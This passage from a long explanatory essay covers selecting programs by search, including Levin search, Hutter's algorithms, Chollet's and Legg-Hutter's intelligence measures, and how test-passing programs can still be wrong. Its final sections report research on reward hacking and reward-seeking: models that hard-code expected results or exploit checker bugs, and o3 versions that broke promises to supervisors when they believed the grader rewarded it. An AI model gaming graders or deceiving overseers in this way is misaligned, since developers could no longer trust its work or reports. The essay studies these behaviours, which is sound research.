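Bits of selection measure how narrow a choice is, and a narrow choice need not involve any understanding. So although the lifelong picker supplies 31 of the 1,000 bits, it would be a mistake to conclude that about 3 percent of the program's intelligence comes from the picker.

Suppose someone has stuck a gold star on the right program. A child who knows only to take the starred one makes a 1,000-bit selection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a similar example, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more unlikely outcomes than Einstein can, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent.

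The number of bits is the same whether the person who attached the star understood the program, copied the star from someone else's list or tried every program in turn. Perhaps, as with the crossword key, the intelligence belongs to that person, but we can't tell from the number of bits.

Identifying the right program by its number in a list is no easier than writing the program out. If all strings of 1,000 bits are listed in numerical order, starting from zero, then the program's number, written as 1,000 binary digits, is the program itself.

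The number of bits also doesn't depend on how the search was done. Suppose two thieves try to open the five-digit lock, with no limit on the number of tries. The first tries every combination at one a second and needs at most 28 hours. The second can feel a slight click when a wheel reaches the correct digit, so he needs to test at most fifty positions. Both select the one correct combination out of 100,000, which is a selection of 16.6 bits. Dembski and Marks distinguish the two searches with a second measure, the bits divided by the number of tries. If both thieves need their maximum number of tries, the first gains about 0.00017 bits per try and the second about 0.33.

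Sometimes the easier of two tasks is worth more bits, the opposite of what people would expect. Another commenter compared two tasks that each produce a string of ten million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must always differ. Only two strings satisfy this, so the task is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds like a nice song. Many more strings satisfy this, so the task is worth fewer bits. Yet a beginner can write a program for the first task in a few lines, while the second takes a composer or something that can do a composer's work.

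Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string really would be harder for a searcher who could only submit whole strings and learn whether they passed. People find it easy because they see at once that a short program produces it. He concluded that what impresses people is more complicated than optimization power. He had never equated the two, and the post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The bits measure neither the resources the search uses ("efficient") nor the range of problems it can handle ("cross-domain").

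### What the search costs

The effort of selecting a program is easiest to measure in tries, time or computation. *ARC-AGI-3*, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures it in tries. The test consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the AI made, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took ten scores 1 percent, so an AI that tries moves blindly scores almost nothing, even if it eventually wins.

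The result depends on which resource one counts. The test counts moves and ignores any computation between them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels when it ran with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. At the same setting, a run through the 55 games of one test set cost about $17,000, or some $315 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 a game. A measure of intelligence that counted computation could therefore rank Astra and people differently from one that counted experience in moves.

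### Whose skill is it?

Range is harder to measure than cost, because a program's skill at a task may come from the person who wrote it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) imagines an engineer who works out how to solve a problem from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. The program solves the problem, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof.

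Chollet therefore separates skill, which is how well a program does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. People tend to confuse the two because they go together in humans. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other tasks, but a chess program may play well without any of those abilities.

In one extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a program that scores 100 percent on the public *ARC-AGI-3* games by replaying moves that people had made.

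The developer's share is usually harder to see. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built supporting software for AI models while looking at only three of the public games. On a game outside those three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with one version of the software. On another, it scored 0 percent both with and without the software. The researchers' strategies happened to suit the first game but not the second, where the model could not compensate for the poor fit.

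According to Chollet, a developer can buy skill in two ways without making a system any more intelligent. One is to build in knowledge of the task, as the engineer did. The other is to supply so much training data that almost every situation the system will meet resembles one it has already seen. A fair test must therefore use situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Chollet's formula for intelligence builds this in. Leaving out some weights, it is the average, over a range of tasks, of

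(skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the share of a good solution that the system contained before it started learning. Experience is the new, relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of a good solution that cannot be derived from what the developer built in or from the simplest program that handles the training cases. Chollet measures all three using the lengths of shortest programs, like K(x) in algorithmic probability. No general method can calculate those lengths, so the formula can guide comparisons between systems but doesn't give exact scores.

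Suppose a monkey types an excellent chess program. No engineer gave the program any knowledge of chess, but Chollet's formula depends on what the program contains, not on how it got there. The program could play chess before it had seen a single game, so its skill counts as prior knowledge and adds almost nothing to its score. If the monkey instead types a program that can learn unfamiliar games from a few examples, that program scores well, just as it would if an engineer had written it. On this measure, as on Block's view of the lookup table, being selected from many programs does not change how intelligent a program is.

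Some people will reject this definition because a program that could already do everything people can do, with nothing left to learn, would score badly, though many would still call it intelligent. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. But his warning about tests applies even if we count such a program as intelligent. Someone who keeps the one program in a billion that solves thirty chosen yes-or-no problems has made a selection of about 30 bits. Random answers would pass that test about once in a billion tries, so the program may have no ability at all. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on problems that weren't used to select it.

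## Selecting a program by a fixed procedure

A computer can run such tests and mark the answers automatically. If it also generates the programs and keeps the first one that passes, nobody has to choose one. This procedure would be a counterexample to the premise that recognising the right program takes intelligence.

In the simplest design, a generator counts through all strings of bits, a machine runs each string as a program, and a checker accepts or rejects whatever the program prints. The search ends with the first accepted output. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The checker multiplies the two numbers that a program prints and compares the product with 8,051. It rejects 81 and 99, whose product is 8,019, and accepts 83 and 97.

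McCarthy, in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. The simple design is meant for these problems, but it needs one change to work.

### Programs that never stop

If the procedure runs the programs one after another, it will get stuck near the start of the list on a short program that loops forever. It can't skip such programs, because Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. A fixed time limit doesn't solve the problem either, because a procedure that abandons every program after a million steps will also abandon a right program that needs two million.

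The solution is to take turns running all the programs, which computer scientists call dovetailing. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces the idea with two programs that solve the same problem. If we don't know which is faster, a computer can alternate between them, one step each, until either finishes. This takes at most about twice as long as running the faster program alone, even if the other would have run forever.

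The same method works for an endless list of programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a scheme, taken from a textbook, that gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. The turns begin 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, no matter how many of the others never stop.

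Programs late in the list run very slowly, because program k gets only one step in every 2^k. About a million strings are shorter than 20 bits, so a 20-bit program comes after all of them and gets less than one step in every 2^1,000,000.

### Levin search

In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a much better way to divide the time. He recalls being excited by the work of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, who had used a universal machine to define the complexity of a string, and noticing that a similar construction gives an optimal search method. According to *levins great discoveries* (2011), a blog post about his results, he published the theorem without saying how to carry out the search.

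*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) sets out the procedure, which runs in phases.

1. Begin with phase 1.
2. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits from its beginning. A program of L bits gets at most 2^(i−L) steps, including the steps the checker needs to test its output.
3. If the checker accepts an output, stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to phase i + 1.

In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, the 3-bit program gets 256 steps, the 10-bit program gets two, and 11-bit programs get their first. An L-bit program's share of the time is proportional to 2^-L, which is also the chance that a monkey with two keys types it on the first attempt.

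To work out the cost, recall that no valid program is the beginning of another. A string of random bits can therefore begin with at most one valid program, so the chances 2^-L for all of them add up to at most 1. Phase i gives each program 2^i × 2^-L steps, so the whole phase takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to that point take fewer than 2^(i+1). Now consider a program of L bits that solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase that allows it t steps, if no other program has succeeded earlier. For that phase, 2^i is less than 2 × 2^L × t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

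4 × 2^L × t

steps, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. If L is 20 and t is 1,000, this comes to about 4.2 billion. The table shows what happens to longer programs that also need 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The second column gives the equivalent length on a 50-key keyboard.

| Program length | Characters | Most steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
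| 20 bits | 3 or 4 | 4.2 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 7 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 51 days |
| 60 bits | 11 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 146,000 years |
| 100 bits | 18 | 5.1 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^17 years |
| 1,000 bits | 177 | 4.3 × 10^304 | 1.4 × 10^288 years |

The case in the last row is infeasible on any hardware. A monkey also needs about 2^L attempts to type a particular program of L bits, so Levin search removes the need for a picker but takes no less work than blind typing.

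Levin search is nevertheless optimal up to a constant factor, because 2^L depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. If somebody discovers a fast method for factoring large numbers, Levin search will be slower than that method by at most a fixed factor, however large the numbers get. But if the method's program is 1,000 bits long, the factor is about 4 × 10^301. Hutter warns that the usual notation, which hides constant factors, can be severely misleading for this reason.

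The procedure also balances a program's length against its speed. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same limit as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand, because the ten extra bits multiply the limit by 1,024 and the shorter running time divides it by 1,000.

A designer who knows something about the problem can speed up the search by giving short codes to instructions that are likely to be useful. If this makes the right program ten bits shorter, the search becomes about a thousand times faster. But *The program is still there* (2026) argues that each bit of knowledge about a problem's structure replaces at most one bit of search. In the paper's model, the amount of search depends on how many parts of a program must change at once before its score changes. If the five-digit lock clicks at each correct digit, for example, only one wheel has to change at a time.

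### Hutter's search through proofs

The checker for 8,051 examines a single answer, so the first program to satisfy it may well be one that just prints 83 and 97. That program is useless for factoring any other number, though this doesn't matter if the user only wanted the factors of 8,051. Someone who wants to reuse the program needs to know that it works on every input, and passing even a great many tests doesn't guarantee that.

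Hutter's algorithm, which he calls M, requires a proof. The user supplies either an exact specification of the desired function or a slow program that computes it. M then does three jobs in parallel:

- With 10 percent of its time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic. Whenever a valid proof shows that some program computes the desired function on every input, within a stated time limit, M puts that program on a shortlist.
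- With another 10 percent, it calculates what those time limits come to for the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the shortlisted program that has the lowest limit so far. It stops when a program finishes.

M can check the proofs without a mathematician because each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a computer can test for this.

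Suppose that a program on the shortlist has the time limit t(x) for input x. Hutter proves that M takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c do not depend on x. Calculating the time limit is usually quick, so for large enough inputs M is only about five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof. Levin's enormous multiplier has mostly turned into an enormous amount to add. This amount, c, doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^302 steps, so "large enough" inputs are far larger than anything a computer could store.

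Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps, and he cites a faster one that takes a multiple of n^2.81. In 2002 nobody knew whether any method needed only a multiple of n^2 × log n. Hutter observed that if one did, M would take at most five times as long on large tables. According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson 2026), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, OpenAI has since proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the method Hutter asked about does not exist. But methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes do exist, and M could in principle have found and used them in 2002, when nobody knew about them.

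The proof requirement therefore rules out programs that merely get the tested cases right, and it allows M to handle problems whose answers are slow to check. Levin search, by contrast, is a poor way to multiply matrices because, as far as Hutter knew, checking each proposed answer took about as long as computing it.

The tradeoff is that M ignores any program that always gives the right answer but has no proof that it does. Hutter thinks this is rarely a serious restriction for well-specified problems, where people usually invent an algorithm and prove that it works. But he says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones. "Write an intelligent program" is poorly specified unless someone can say exactly what counts as intelligent.

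### Checking without understanding

Checking an answer to a well-specified problem takes no insight. Anyone who can multiply, or a mechanical calculator, can check proposed factors of 8,051. A program that does this contains no solutions, unlike the answer key to the crossword sheets, and the person who wrote it needn't know any. The same few lines of code would check proposed factors of a 600-digit number that nobody has factored.

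Another standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With 100 variables there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to assign the values. But if there are 400 conditions, a checker can test an assignment by looking up at most 1,200 values, and it does not need a method for finding a solution.

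The P versus NP problem is whether finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. They reported on 28 November 2026 that the question was still open and that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different.

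AI has recently produced two results close to this question, and they have opposite implications. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it too. Finding a solution is therefore somewhat closer in difficulty to checking one than most experts had thought. However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every problem that fits in a computer's memory.

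Then in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the October result had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent and the November result had raised it to 96.

Whether P equals NP would affect how long a selection procedure takes, but not whether it needs a picker. If P equals NP, some program solves every solvable 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. Levin search is slower than that program only by a constant factor, so it also runs in polynomial time on these problems. We could write Levin search down today without knowing which program it would find. The constant might still be too large for the search to be useful, and Basu and Sabin similarly note that a proof that P equals NP need not provide a practical shortcut.

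If P and NP are different, there is no general way to remove the exponential slowdown of Levin search. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether the slowdown could instead grow as a fixed power of the program's length. For any solvable 3-SAT problem with n variables, a program that just prints a solution is fast and only slightly longer than n bits. If the slowdown grew only as a fixed power of program length, Levin search would always find this program quickly. It would then solve every solvable 3-SAT problem quickly, and P would equal NP.

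### A score for intelligence

The monkeys argument requires an intelligent program rather than one that factors numbers. Hutter considered this case in an earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Suppose some program of a certain length behaves intelligently enough and takes a certain time to choose each action. One could run every program up to that length for that amount of time and use the best output. Hutter identifies this as the typing monkeys idea and says the difficult part is selecting the program with the best output, especially since the selection must also finish in a limited time.

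To select programs for intelligence, a checker needs a definition of intelligence precise enough for a machine to apply. Legg and Hutter (2007) offer one in *Universal Intelligence*. They begin with the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The environment can be a simple game. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

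Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter choose these weights so that agents benefit from using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations.

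Suppose there are only three environments, with lengths of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere, so it scores 1/1,024. A simple learner earns half the reward in each of the two shorter environments and nothing in the longest, so it scores half of 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/64, which is 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

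No program can calculate this score exactly, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. Dovetailing, which alternates between the candidates a few steps at a time, would eventually reveal a shorter description if one existed, but if none existed we would never know when to stop looking. There are also infinitely many environments, so a practical test could use only a sample of them, and an agent might do well on the sample and badly elsewhere.

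The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is uncomputable. No program behaves exactly like it, so the monkeys would never type one even if they typed forever. A selection procedure could at best find a program that scores well.

Hutter's earlier paper describes a computable substitute that doesn't calculate the score. In each round, every program up to a chosen length outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. The system takes the action with the highest estimate. A worthless program could print a large number, like the short programs in the monkeys' pile that print "I am the one you are looking for", so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account, calls this selection criterion the crucial part of the work. If the programs can be up to l bits long and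 each runs for t steps, every round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With 1,000-bit programs, the system would need more than 10^301 steps to choose a single action.

### Is designing an AGI exponentially hard?

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, asks whether this enormous amount of computation is unavoidable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a very wide range of problems.) Given a measure like Legg and Hutter's, designing an AGI amounts to finding a program with a high score. The essay conjectures that this search gets exponentially harder as the program gets longer.

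Support for the conjecture comes mainly from analogies. One is that an AGI would be a "magic wand", since people could solve any problem by delegating it to the AGI, and theorems often rule out such universal solutions. Another concerns Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the observations so far. If the method considers only programs that run for at most T steps, it takes about T × 2^T steps, but a device that solved the hardest problems in NP would make it manageable.

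An obvious objection to the conjecture is that evolution produced human brains. The author replies that evolution probably succeeded by extraordinary luck, and that we observe its success only because we would not exist without it. On this view, the practical way to create superhuman intelligence is to reverse engineer the brain.

One reader of the essay pointed out that a problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be easy at the sizes that matter. The author agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible even if the conjecture were true.

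Another reader suggested a loophole. A short program could produce an AGI whose code begins with a long search, leaving all the hard work until after the AGI is delivered. The author answered that the measure should take computing time into account, so such an AGI would score badly. This reply is correct, but it makes Legg and Hutter's formula a bad checker, because the formula ignores computing time. Hutter's exhaustive system is a short program, and with generous limits it would score very well. A procedure that searched for a high score might therefore return a program too slow to choose even its first move in any practical amount of time.

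A third reader argued that exhaustive search is unbeatable only if failed attempts give no information about where to look next. In real problems, they do give such information. I think this is the strongest objection, and later events support it. The AI models that proved the 2026 results on 3-SAT and VP versus VNP consist of billions of numbers, far too many for blind search, and nobody built them by reverse engineering a brain. Developers trained them by making many small adjustments, guided by a measure of how wrong the current version was. This doesn't refute the conjecture as a claim about the hardest cases, but it shows that a program's length alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

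### What becomes of the picker

Borel's illiterate foremen could run any of these procedures, given enough time and a book of rules. They would multiply the numbers on each page, compare the product with 8,051, and keep the first page that matched. They would end up with the right factors without needing intelligence to recognise them. Recognising a right answer therefore doesn't always take intelligence, because for many problems a mechanical rule can check the answer.

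But someone had to write that rule, so a defender of the objection can still say that the intelligence comes from that person. This is hard to believe for factoring, since a child who has just learned multiplication could write the rule that the product must be 8,051 without being able to factor anything. It is more plausible for intelligence itself, because Legg and Hutter needed a theory of what intelligence is to write their rule, which measures intelligence by rewards across computable environments, and the result was a formula that no computer can evaluate.

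## When a program passes the test but is not the right one

Borel's foremen can rely on multiplication to check an answer, because any two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 are correct. Most tests of programs are weaker because they cover only some of the cases that matter. The selection procedure keeps any program that passes, even if it fails on the other cases.

### Passing by luck

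Suppose that one random program in 2^100 is right, and that one in 2^60 is wrong but passes the test. Among 2^100 random programs, we would expect one right program and 2^40 wrong ones that pass. A program that passes therefore has about a one in 2^40 chance of being right, or roughly one in a trillion. Generating more programs doesn't help, because the expected proportion of right programs among those that pass stays the same.

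A program that passes the test is probably right only if a wrong program's chance of passing is smaller than the chance that a random program is right. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions, and wrong programs answer them at random. Each question then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong programs. Sixty questions give the hopeless odds above. A hundred leave about one wrong program for every right one, and 110 leave about one wrong program for every thousand right ones.

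In *COS 511*, a set of notes on a Princeton machine-learning course, Sinha (2019) describes a classroom demonstration of the same effect. Each of the 95 students wrote down a string of twenty 0s and 1s, and the lecturer, Rob Schapire, wrote one on the board that he had chosen by tossing a coin. The best student matched eight of the first ten digits but only six of the next ten. A random guesser gets at least eight digits out of ten about 5.5 percent of the time, so about five of the students should manage it by luck, even though such a score looks like skill.

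### How many test cases are enough?

Some wrong programs give the right answer in nearly every case, which makes them much harder to catch than programs that guess at random. The finite-class bound, a formula from learning theory, covers both kinds. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

Suppose a procedure chooses among N programs, and the user will accept one that is wrong in up to a fraction e of cases. The user wants the chance of getting a worse program to be at most d. If the test cases are random and independent, a program that is wrong more often than e passes a single case with probability less than 1 − e. It passes all m cases with probability less than (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most N such programs, so the chance that any of them passes is at most N × exp(−em). Setting this equal to d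 and solving for m gives

m = (ln N + ln(1/d))/e.

The table shows the result for a tolerance of 1 percent and a confidence of 99 percent, so e and d are both 0.01.

| Program length | Number of programs | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1,850 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10^301 | 70,000 |
| 1 million bits | 10^301,030 | 69 million |

Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs but adds only about 69 test cases. Karlin (2017), in *CSE 522*, states the bound in terms of length and treats the amount of data separately from the running time. Testing a program can be easy even when searching for it is infeasible. An ordinary computer could easily run one short program on 70,000 cases, but no computer could try 10^301 programs.

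The user ends up with only one program, but the number of programs, N, still matters because the procedure kept that one for passing the test. Schapire's class likewise noticed the best student because of the eight matching digits. Sinha's notes include a tempting but faulty proof that leaves N out, which would reduce the requirement from 70,000 cases to about 460. That figure would be correct if someone had written down a single program before seeing the test. But with 2^1,000 programs to choose from, an enormous number of bad ones could pass 460 cases.

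A program that is wrong in 1 percent of cases is still not the right program. Lowering the tolerance to one error in a million raises the number of test cases needed to about 700 million, and the formula gives no finite number for a tolerance of zero. Anyone who needs certainty must test every case or require a proof, as Hutter's algorithm does.

### When later cases differ from the tested ones

The bound holds only if the test cases and the later cases come from the same source, though as Karlin notes, that source can be of any kind. If the source changes after the test, the guarantee no longer applies.

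Suppose someone wants a program that identifies leap years and tests candidates on every year from 1901 to 2099. The rule "divisible by four" passes all 199 tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. More tests from the same period would not expose the mistake. If the test years came from the whole calendar, the rule would be wrong in three years out of every 400, or 0.75 percent. That is within the 1 percent tolerance, so the bound would not guarantee that the tests exclude the rule.

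Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention two well-known examples. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In the other, a program that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognise which hospital each image came from. Neither fault shows up as long as the coin stays where it is and the X-rays come from the same hospitals.

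*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a computer selecting a reward rather than a program. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had designed a reward by hand, which an agent earned by keeping its simulated needs satisfied. When they added an easy action that reset those needs, the agents kept using it and stopped solving their task. In the 2026 paper, they had a computer search for a better reward by adjusting twelve parameters, then retrained the agent with a free reset action that had not been available during the search. The selected reward gave no protection against this shortcut.

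### Programs that memorise the answers

Block's machine stored a reply to everything a judge could type, but a program can pass a test by storing only the answers to the questions on it.

If the test's answers come to T bits, a program that memorises them is about T bits long, plus a short routine for looking them up. A monkey with two keys types it with a probability of roughly 2^-T. The monkey types a right program of L bits with probability 2^-L, so the right program is about 2^(T−L) times as likely as the memorising one. Suppose the right program is 1,000 bits long. If the test has 900 yes-or-no questions with no pattern in their answers, the memorising program is about 2^100 times as likely as the right one. With 1,010 questions, the right program is about a thousand times as likely as the memorising one.

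This is far fewer than the 70,000 cases in the table because it covers only one kind of wrong program. A program that is wrong in one case in a hundred has about one chance in 26,000 of passing 1,010 random tests, but there may be vastly more than 26,000 such programs. The finite-class bound accounts for all of them.

T also has to be a measure of the information in the answers, and the number of bits may be much smaller than the number of questions. Suppose a test asks 1,000 questions in a fixed order, and the answer to all but ten is "no". A program can pass by printing "no" except at ten listed positions. The list takes about 78 bits. Even with a few hundred bits of other code, this program is far more likely to be typed at random than a right program of 1,000 bits.

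Tests with long answers eliminate memorising programs much faster. A 300-digit factor contains nearly 1,000 bits, so a program that stored one such factor for each of two 600-digit numbers would need about 2,000 bits. A 1,000-bit program that could actually factor numbers would be far more likely.

### The shortest, fastest program that passes

Someone with unlimited computing power might generate every program up to a certain length, run them all on the test, and return the shortest, fastest one that passes. The shortest program may not be the fastest, so the selection rule must trade length against speed, as Levin search does.

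The preference for short programs excludes those that memorise the answers, provided that the test demands more bits than the right program contains. The preference for fast ones excludes programs that depend on the unlimited computer. For example, a very short program can factor any number by trying every possible divisor. It gives correct answers and would pass the test, but on an ordinary computer it would never finish with a 600-digit number. (The rule should count steps rather than seconds, because the time a program takes on the unlimited computer reveals nothing about how it would run elsewhere.)

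Neither preference helps with the leap-year program. "Divisible by four" is both shorter and faster than the full rule, so the procedure will return it unless the test includes a year like 1900.

The preference for short programs can make this problem worse. If the testing software keeps the expected answers in a file that candidates can open, a program of perhaps only a few dozen characters can pass by copying them, however hard the task is. Another program might exploit a bug in the programming language to make the checker report a pass. A person might never think of such a bug, but a search through all short programs will find it if any of them exploits it. A careful designer would therefore use a language in which candidates can only return an answer, and would test the selected program again on a different system.

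In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) argues against preferring short programs, because having the shortest description is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform best on new cases. Bennett instead proposes choosing the "weakest" of the models that fit the examples, meaning the one that can be used to complete the widest range of tasks. Bennett proves that this choice is optimal and reports experiments in which it did substantially better than choosing the shortest description. The proof applies within a particular framework, which treats a mind as part of its environment and not as a program on a separate machine.

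Even Bennett accepts that the simplest model wins in the long run if a computable process produced the data. When some program is right, the reason is that only finitely many programs are shorter than the shortest right one, and each of them is wrong about something. If random tests keep arriving from all the cases that matter, each of them will eventually fail. The disagreement therefore matters most when there are few tests and many programs pass them all but behave differently elsewhere.

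### Programs that please the grader

So far, the wrong programs have passed by luck, by memorising, or by exploiting a gap in the test. A more capable program might pass because it has worked out what the test rewards.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes an AI model that could pass a programming test by writing the expected results directly into its code. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. The result is what the developers wanted, but the model might have cheated if it had expected to get away with it. Meinke calls such a model reward-seeking, which differs from reward-hacking, or getting a high score by unintended actions. A simple game-playing program can reward-hack without any concept of a grader, and the model in Meinke's example seeks reward without hacking.

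The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an automatic grader acts as the checker. It scores a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for the grader's approval produces the same outputs as one that aims to do what the developers want, so no score can distinguish them.

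Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whose preference the model followed.

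The researchers put the claims in documents rather than instructions because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions, or recognise it as a test. They gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership agreed, and adopted the style.

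Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

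The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a more important choice. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. For a late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

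The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

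The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the trend may not be general. The blogger vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reports that the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The o3 study is still good evidence that a fixed grader can select for this tendency, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

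More varied tests help against memorising but may make this problem worse. A memorising program needs more bits for every new test, but a program that works out what a grader wants can use the same ability each time. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start of training, provided the tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which would help researchers test such arguments.

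Whether a search through random programs would favour grader-pleasers depends on their length. A program that contained the right behaviour, a way to recognise tests and different behaviour outside them would usually be longer than the right program, and therefore rarer. But a grader-pleaser can work out what to do from what the grader rewards instead of storing the right behaviour, so it may be shorter than the right program if the grader is simpler than what the designers wanted.

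### What a picker might notice

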